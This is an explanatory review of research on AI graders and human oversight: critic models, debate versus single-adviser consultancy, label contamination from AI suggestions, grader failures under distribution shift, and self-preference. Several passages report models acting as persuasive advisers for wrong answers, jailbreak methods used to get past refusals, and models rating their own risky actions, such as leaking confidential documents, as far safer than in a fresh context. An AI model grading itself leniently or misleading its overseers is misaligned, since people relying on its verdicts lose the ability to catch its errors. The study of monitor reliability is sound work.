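In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir-private". CriticGPT pointed out the flaw.

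The human reviewers were contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years, and they took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues tested them and the model on bugs ChatGPT had introduced itself, which a contractor had already noticed, and on subtle bugs that contractors had planted in code ChatGPT had written.

Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63 per cent of the time for the natural bugs and more than 80 per cent of the time for the planted ones. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, but it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than they did.

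In the human–AI teams, a contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams' critiques were more complete than those written by people alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those written by people alone. So the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. This would be valuable at a company like MagicSchool, where false alarms took up analysts' time.

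McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave answers rated flawless a substantially lower rating in only 6 per cent of cases. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and the critique may have swayed the second contractor. The study didn't measure anyone's confidence, so we can't tell from it whether critiques improve reviewers' calibration.

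### Debates before a non-expert judge

An AI critic can mislead a reviewer if nobody contradicts it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lies would be easier to refute than to defend.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position, although real advisers are usually right more than half the time.

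The table gives the judges' final accuracy and, where available, a measure of calibration. Lower is better for both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

| Study | Debaters | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: consultancy | Calibration: debate | Calibration: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | ECE 0.11 | ECE 0.17 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | ECE 0.16 | ECE 0.17 |
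| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | Brier 0.231 | Brier 0.335 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | – | – |

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote short passages. The human debaters, most of whom belonged to New York University's debating team, stood in for more capable future AI systems.

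Debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judges 40 per cent of the time. Consultancy that looks safe with today's AI consultants might therefore fail with more persuasive ones.

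The judges gave probabilities and were overconfident at the top of the scale. After human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right 88 per cent of the time. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so immediately answering 50 per cent every time would score −1. The judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.20 of the consultancy score, so overconfidence left the judges worse off than if they had always answered 50 per cent, even though they were right 74 per cent of the time. If they had put 74 per cent on every answer they chose, they would have scored −0.83 before the penalty.

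Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 on which people already held strong opinions, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 per cent with consultancy. Judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

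A judge who always reported 50 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.25. The debate judges did only slightly better, and the consultancy judges did much worse. Part of the problem may be the confidence scale, which ran from 0 to 100. Some judges started with a confidence below 40 in the answer they had just chosen, even though the more likely of two answers must have a probability of at least 50 per cent.

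In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each person judge a single case about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. By design, about half the people began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The percentages suggest groups of 92 and 80 people. If so, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

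The same study shows why a test of AI help should also measure how well the AI does alone. GPT-5.2 was right about 85 per cent of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people were after reading one. Reading a debate raised its accuracy to 90 per cent but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent. The design of the human groups lowered their scores, but a developer who only wanted correct answers to these questions would still do better to ask GPT-5.2.

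Debate may help mainly when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In the same study, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting judges answer directly when no text was hidden. A reviewer with access to an agent's whole log is closer to the case with no hidden text, unless the log is too long to read.

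### How AI suggestions contaminate reference labels

In many companies, the AI helps only by giving a verdict, which a person then confirms or changes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of help. It seems to report the experiment that Tallam's column describes, in which suggestions made people more confident but no faster. In the experiment, 410 crowd workers tagged quotations from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccines, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw tags suggested by a model and others saw none. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

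Without suggestions, the crowd's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent on average. With suggestions, the overlap was 81 to 87 per cent, whether or not the workers knew that the suggestions came from an AI. Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they hadn't stopped paying attention altogether.

Schroeder and colleagues then tested the same GPT-4 tags against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score (higher is better) was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced.

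This contamination can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a safety grader gives 100 verdicts, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 80 are right. Its ECE should be 0.10. If reviewers see its verdicts before labelling and accept half of its 20 mistakes, their labels will match 90 verdicts and its measured ECE will be zero. The developer would conclude that the grader was perfectly calibrated.

AI suggestions also increase agreement among reviewers, which a tester might mistake for a sign of reliable labels. The overlap between GPT-4's tags and those that all five workers chose rose from 8 per cent without suggestions to 38 per cent when the interface highlighted the tags in advance. Experts may resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but Schroeder and colleagues didn't test any experts.

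### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can have less influence on people's judgements if it leaves out its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, asked crowd workers whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict with a confidence level. Ten groups of workers saw different parts of this output or none of it. The test used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

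Workers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86 per cent of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71 per cent for workers without help. But on sentences that it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than workers without help, who were right on 62 per cent. Workers who saw only search results and quotations were right on 79 per cent of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly and 64 per cent of those it had judged wrongly. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

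In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and they were less accurate when shown everything than when given no help. A company that tests an assistant on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again once those reviewers have experience.

Offering raters several answers instead of one verdict hasn't solved the problem either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on safety-related tasks, with 416 raters and 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by agents, and answering factual and cultural questions. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini divided the task into parts and left the uncertain ones to the rater.

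The majority answer of three raters was correct on 62.5 per cent of items without help, 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the divided task. But on items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 37 per cent without help to 21 per cent with its candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36 to 22 per cent with the divided task. People recognised 90 per cent of the detailed unsafe agent plans without help, but 81 and 85 per cent with the two kinds of help. They became better at recognising safe plans, but a company that uses reviewers to stop dangerous actions might not think this makes up for missing more unsafe ones.

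Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so AI help may not explain all of the difference. Still, the results fit the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found.

### When a combination beats both members

People and AI can also work separately, with a rule that decides whose verdict to use. If the AI handles most items and people handle the rest, the gain over using the AI alone is

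gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on them)

People can therefore be less accurate overall and still improve the result, provided that they do better on the items they receive.

In Jain and colleagues' study, an AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. When this share was 62 per cent or less, people decided instead. This was the case for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6 per cent. On those, the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI's 60.5 per cent, so using the human verdicts raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points.

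| Study | People alone (majority) | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, with evidence for the people | – | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The gains in the first two rows may be slightly too large. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gains, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. The raters who saw evidence also took part later than the unaided ones, and practice may have helped them. In the later round, the combination with unaided raters reached 90.3 per cent.

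*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from combining crowd workers with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The gain was 0.4 percentage points, or about four of 952 items, which could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was much more accurate than the crowd workers, so they could help on only a few items.

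On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was also no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A rule based on that confidence therefore sends people an essentially random selection of questions, and on two of the three deception datasets people were less accurate than the AI. Adjusting the confidence to match the AI's average accuracy wouldn't fix this, because the confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

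People and AI made different mistakes. In one deception dataset, people noticed social manipulation, while GPT-5-mini noticed technical threats. Shi and colleagues tried to use such differences by having a model read each item and choose between the human and AI answers. This method kept more of the people's corrections than a rule based on the AI's consistency, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

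In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 per cent to 78.0 per cent. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the rules were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than people or the AI, whichever was better, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

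Much of that 12.7 per cent may never be recoverable. On a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the items the AI got wrong, and no rule could identify those items in advance. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, so people probably have less to add on easier tasks.

The answers of people working without AI help still complemented a model's better than a second model's did. The correlation between these people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's. When people had AI help, their errors overlapped more with the models'.

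## When does a grader that passed its test stop being reliable?

A grader can become unreliable when the items it judges no longer resemble the ones in its test. Statisticians call this distribution shift. A company might test a grader on last year's chatbot, then use it on a new one that apologises more and gets different questions. The share of harmful answers may also be much lower in ordinary use than in the test. Any of these changes can affect how often the grader is right, even if its model, prompt and rubric stay the same.

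### When harm is rarer than in the test

Suppose a grader flags 90 per cent of harmful responses and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 responses.

| | 30% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 2,700 of 3,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 350 of 7,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 11% | 85% |

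The error rates are the same in both columns, but nearly nine in ten flags were correct during the test, and most are now wrong. MagicSchool's graders had an extreme version of this problem, with 0.6 per cent of their flags correct at one stage.

The grader's probabilities also become miscalibrated when the base rate changes. If 70 per cent of the responses that it rated at 0.7 in the test really were harmful, the odds of harm for those responses were 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The base rate in the test was 30 per cent, which gives odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. By Bayes' rule, the evidence in the responses therefore multiplied the odds by 2.33/0.43 = 5.4. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the same evidence gives odds of (0.01/0.99) × 5.4 = 0.055, or a probability of about 5 per cent. The grader still ranks responses just as well, so its AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem.

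Content moderators often work with such low rates. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes review queues, such as those filled by unreliable user reports, in which most items break no rules. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), an early test of language models as moderators, the models did worse on a realistic mix of content than on a balanced one. But 48 per cent of the items they appeared to flag wrongly seemed to break the community's rules, so some of the apparent errors came from the reference labels. The models' performance also changed over time, so a company using a commercial model may have to repeat its test even if its traffic stays the same.

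A tester can correct for a new base rate if the grader's error rates stay fixed, as they do in the simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). A real grader's error rates can change too.

### When different models write the answers

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested how much graders' accuracy depends on where the responses come from. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, using plain repetition and four automated methods for getting past refusals. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz rated the rest.

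Four graders, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, did little better than chance (50 per cent) on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Among responses to the plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45 per cent of those written by Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent of those written by Gemma 27B. Another grader, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the method of asking. Chance is 0.5, so moving JailJudge's cut-off would hardly have helped.

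Despite these figures, the graders could do better than chance on everything the models wrote. People labelled only responses that a judge model called StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the set contained few of the plain refusals that any grader can recognise. For example, a grader that correctly passes 800 such refusals and gets half of 200 flagged responses right has an overall accuracy of 90 per cent. So the high scores in earlier validation studies and the low ones here may both be correct.

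A reported attack success rate depends on the responses the grader flags, and people considered only 1,437 of those 6,642 responses harmful, or 22 per cent (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its responses, so more attempts give more chances for a false alarm. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. In one comparison, this moved a method that relies on many attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. The adjustment can only lower the rates, but nobody labelled the unflagged responses, and counting any harmful ones among them would raise the rates.

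The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before counting it as a success. If 30 per cent of flags are correct and the errors are independent, five flags give an 83 per cent chance that at least one response is harmful. But the errors may not be independent, because on several requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues also published two test sets. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four graders judged correctly, and is meant for testing new graders. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, and this restriction raised the graders' average accuracy from 57 to 70 per cent. That gain is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A developer who used only those requests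 would also learn less about subtle harms, which are harder to judge.

A grader's calibration, like its accuracy, depends on the model being graded. Liu and colleagues had already found that WildGuard's calibration error was four times as high for one chatbot's responses as for another's. A good result on one test set also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judge models on several benchmarks, and some models' ranks differed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

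### When the style changes

A grader may also respond to wording that has nothing to do with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of responses about misinformation, self-harm and three other subjects. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the judge should have called a tie. Another test paired responses from two different models and measured how much adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate. The paper also measured the effect of swapping the order of the responses.

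| Judge | Apology, same response | Apology, different models | Order, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The figures are percentage points, and a positive number favours the response with the apology or the one shown first. The largest effect was 97 or 98 points, for GPT-4 Turbo (the paper gives both figures). When two responses are otherwise the same, even a slight preference can settle every case, so this doesn't mean that apologies decide 98 per cent of real comparisons. In comparisons between different models, the largest shift from apologies was 15 points, still enough to make one of two equally safe models look clearly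 safer.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The larger Llama and Command models were less affected by apologies than their smaller versions when the responses came from different models, but more affected by order. Larger models mostly agreed better with people, so a developer who chose a judge by agreement alone could end up with one that is more sensitive to order.

A grader can pass a test of agreement by relying on a feature that is only correlated with safety. Suppose half the responses in a test are safe, and 80 per cent of the safe ones but only 10 per cent of the unsafe ones begin with an apology. A grader that judged a response safe only if it began with an apology would be right 85 per cent of the time. If a new model then gave safe answers without apologising, the grader would judge all of those answers unsafe.

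Some biases, such as a preference for longer answers, may have faded. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no such preference in any of its 21 models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found only a small effect when they lengthened responses without changing their meaning. Claude and Gemini gave longer answers higher scores in Williams and colleagues' Rwandan study, but those answers may also have contained more information.

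### When the definition of harm changes

A company may need its grader to learn new facts or apply a new policy. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders on both, including three built for safety work. The graders mostly judged users' prompts, not chatbots' responses.

On 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, giving the graders a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised their average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10 per cent. Irrelevant explanations did little harm to the scores. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the graders already knew them.

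The graders were much worse at applying new definitions of what is safe. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. On the 779 prompts in those four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5 per cent. So if an addiction clinic's rubric said that advice on testing drugs for contaminants is acceptable, the grader might still give its usual verdict.

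High agreement with experts on an ordinary validation test doesn't show that a grader is using the experts' rubric. The graders were about equally accurate with or without the researchers' standard definition in the prompt, because that definition resembled what they had learned in training.

The graders could follow unusual instructions that had little to do with the usual meaning of safety, and most made no mistakes when told that only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to new definitions as they had with the original labels. So the graders seem to have been able to apply the new definitions, but used their existing meaning of "unsafe" when that word was the label.

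There are reasons to prefer graders that don't adapt easily. If a grader perfectly followed each developer's own definition of harm, a developer could halve its reported failure rate by relaxing the definition. Alloula and colleagues also warn that a more adaptable grader is more easily swayed by incorrect or irrelevant information. The large developers already agree on a good deal. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a list of 13 kinds of hazard for the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

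However, a standard learned in training can change with the next version of the model, and nobody outside the company can read it. A published definition with a fixed set of expert-labelled items would be more stable for comparisons between developers. A company with its own policy needs a different check, such as reversing one rule in the rubric, rerunning the grader, and counting how many of the affected verdicts change.

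### When the grader judges its own work

A grader may also favour its own answers, which matters when a company uses its latest model to grade the same model. This self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often each of 12 judges passed a criterion that the output had actually failed:

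self-preference ratio = share of its own failures wrongly passed / share of unrelated models' failures wrongly passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a test of following instructions, most judges' ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were significantly higher than 1. On code, 97 per cent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but its ratio was 20, meaning that mistakes were much more likely when it judged its own code. This might have been because bugs in GPT-5's code are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

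They also tested the judges on HealthBench's medical answers. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, and the smallest Gemma model scored its own almost 11 points higher. Both Llama judges had ratios below 1.

The evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker. The two larger Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma by 3.1 and 4.4 points, which Pombal and colleagues describe as a family effect, but two judges from another family, Qwen, overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a better design for this question, in which no judge scores its own outputs. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong evidence that its judges scored models from their own families more leniently.

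Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement, because a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only 51 per cent of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. One Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average 30 per cent chance of being the better choice, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

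The direction of the bias also varies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own outputs, 9 were biased against them, and 3 showed almost no bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

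In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action either in a new conversation or in the original conversation, where the action had apparently taken place. The models often rated it as less risky in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. When models rated their own code, the AUROC for separating working from faulty code fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 when they wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

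Models were most lenient when grading an action they had just produced. This leniency was weak or absent for actions written by other models or people, and simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference. Testers often use a fixed set of actions written by others, so a grader can do well in the test and then be too lenient about its own work. A company that wants an agent to check itself should therefore test it on actions it has just taken.

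### Do people have the same weaknesses?

Rare harm raises the share of false alarms for human graders too. If a paediatrician had the same error rates as the grader in the first table, just as large a share of the cases they flagged would be false alarms.

People may also favour their own work or work like it. Khullar and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge their past choices more favourably than the options they rejected. The Rwandan clinicians in Williams and colleagues' study preferred human-written answers, which may be another example. The clinicians were less influenced by length than Claude or Gemini were.

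These studies provide almost no human comparison for the other weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave the apology and order tests only to models. They assumed that adding an apology leaves a response exactly as safe, but some people might also prefer the apologetic version. Alloula and colleagues had professional annotators label each prompt's subject and severity once, then used those labels to work out the correct verdicts under each new definition, so no person had to apply a definition they disagreed with. A paediatrician might find that harder than a crowd worker would, because she has stronger views on what is safe for a child.

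Schwinn and colleagues treated people's labels as the truth, so their study can't show whether people also become less accurate when the model or the method of asking changes. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts, which suggests that the task was much easier for people than for the graders. But the labels recorded whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so the task needed little expert knowledge.

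None of these studies compares experts with non-experts under a shift. Researchers could do so by giving both groups the pairs from *Safer or Luckier?* and randomly choosing who sees the version with the apology.

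## How can a miscalibrated grader be corrected, and how many expert labels does it take?

Developers can correct the probability of harm that a grader gives to a single response, or the overall share of responses that it calls harmful. A few dozen expert labels can be enough to improve the probabilities on one task, while a useful estimate of the overall share usually takes a few hundred. Correcting the overall share doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so a company that acts on individual responses has to correct the probabilities or send doubtful cases to experts.

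### Adjusting the probabilities

The simplest corrections leave the grader as it is and convert its probabilities into new ones. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T:

new probability = σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) / T)

Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The tester chooses T by trying different values on expert-labelled responses and keeping the one with the lowest log loss.

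Temperature scaling suits a grader that is too extreme in both directions. It does little for the grader that gave 200 responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because that grader overstated the risk at every level. Raising the temperature would lower the 0.9 but also raise the 0.1, which was already too high. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can lower all three probabilities.

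Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher probability from the grader never means a lower risk. The tester sorts the responses by the grader's probability and replaces each probability with the share of harmful responses in its group. If a group has a lower share than the group below it, the tester merges the two. For example, if the grader had also given 0.6 to 20 responses and 6 of them were harmful, their share of 0.30 would be below the 0.35 for the group at 0.5. The merged group would have 27 harmful responses out of 80, and all 80 would get a probability of 0.34.

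The table shows the best fit of each method to the original 200 responses.

| Grader's probability | Share harmful | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Isotonic regression fits perfectly here, but it is also the method most likely to fit chance patterns in the labels. If the grader gave 0.97 to only three responses and all three were harmful, isotonic regression would turn 0.97 into 1, and a later harmless response scored 0.97 would make the log loss infinite. With few labels, temperature scaling is safer because it estimates only one number.

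None of these methods helps a grader tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling normally keep the responses in the same order by score, and isotonic regression can change that order only by creating ties.

### Using the raters' disagreement

A developer who can retrain the grader can teach it to predict what share of experts would call a response harmful. If seven of ten experts call a response harmful, training on their split rewards a probability of 0.7, while training on the majority verdict rewards a probability of 1. Training on majority verdicts can therefore make the grader overconfident about cases that divide experts. However, training on the split works best with several ratings per response.

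Prompting can achieve something similar without retraining. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had judge models choose the better of two answers. The researchers showed the judge five choices made by one human annotator, repeated this for five annotators, and averaged the judge's probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of chatbot answers fell from 0.217 to 0.095. It also fell to 0.113 when the researchers assigned the annotators' choices at random, so most of the improvement on that dataset didn't come from imitating real people. Averaging over several different prompts may have made the judge's probabilities less extreme.

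It is also possible to model why a judge's scores differ from people's. Bridge, a method from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, places each answer on a hidden scale and assumes that

judge's position = β × people's position + γ × features

The features are properties that might influence the judge, such as the answer's length. To fit the model, the tester gets the judge's probability for every possible score, from its token probabilities or by running it many times. The tester then finds the position on the hidden scale that best explains those probabilities, and uses a regression to predict human ratings from that position and the features.

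For example, a judge might give a long answer an 88 per cent chance of being harmless, which is a log-odds of 2. If the answer is 200 words longer than average and, by the model's estimate, each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the judge's log-odds, the correction subtracts 1. This lowers the probability to 73 per cent, with β at 1 and the other settings at zero. With yes-or-no verdicts and no features, Bridge is the same as Platt scaling.

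Maia Polo and colleagues report that Bridge improved accuracy and calibration for six judges on two general benchmarks, neither about safety. The method also provides a statistical test of whether each feature matters. But it moves the judge towards the human raters even when the raters, rather than the judge, are biased. Using it in the Rwandan study could have given the judges the clinicians' preference for human-written answers, whether or not that preference was justified.

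### Correcting the total

A developer often wants to know what share of a model's responses is harmful, rather than which ones are. The grader's flags include the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. Solving for the true rate gives

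true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning that the grader does better than chance.

Suppose a grader flags 12 per cent of 10,000 responses as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of harmful responses is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 per cent. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9 per cent. At 0.88, every flag could be a false alarm. The estimate changes this much because most responses are harmless, so a small change in specificity adds or removes hundreds of false alarms.

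Experts therefore need to measure the grader's error rates carefully, and the published result should include the uncertainty in those measurements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that does this. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among n responses, θ is the estimated true rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The experts measured these on m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses. The published interval also makes small adjustments that improve its accuracy when there are few labels.

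With 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses labelled by experts, the 95 per cent interval for the example runs from about 2 to 14 per cent. Treating the grader's error rates as exact would give an interval of 8.5 to 10.2 per cent, which is too narrow. Grading ten times as many responses would hardly narrow the wider interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 100 harmless responses.

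The same paper recommends using a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labels between harmless and harmful responses. In this example, its rule gives about 157 harmless and 43 harmful responses, which would narrow the interval from roughly 12 percentage points to under 10. But at a true rate of 9.3 per cent, experts would have to read about 460 random responses to find 43 harmful ones. Searching only the flagged responses would leave out every harmful response the grader missed, making the grader's sensitivity look perfect.

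### How many expert labels can a grader save?

If experts are going to label responses anyway, they could label a random sample of the model's output and estimate the harm rate without a grader. With 200 responses and a true rate of 9.3 per cent, the interval would be about 5 to 13 per cent, which is narrower than the interval from the error-rate correction.

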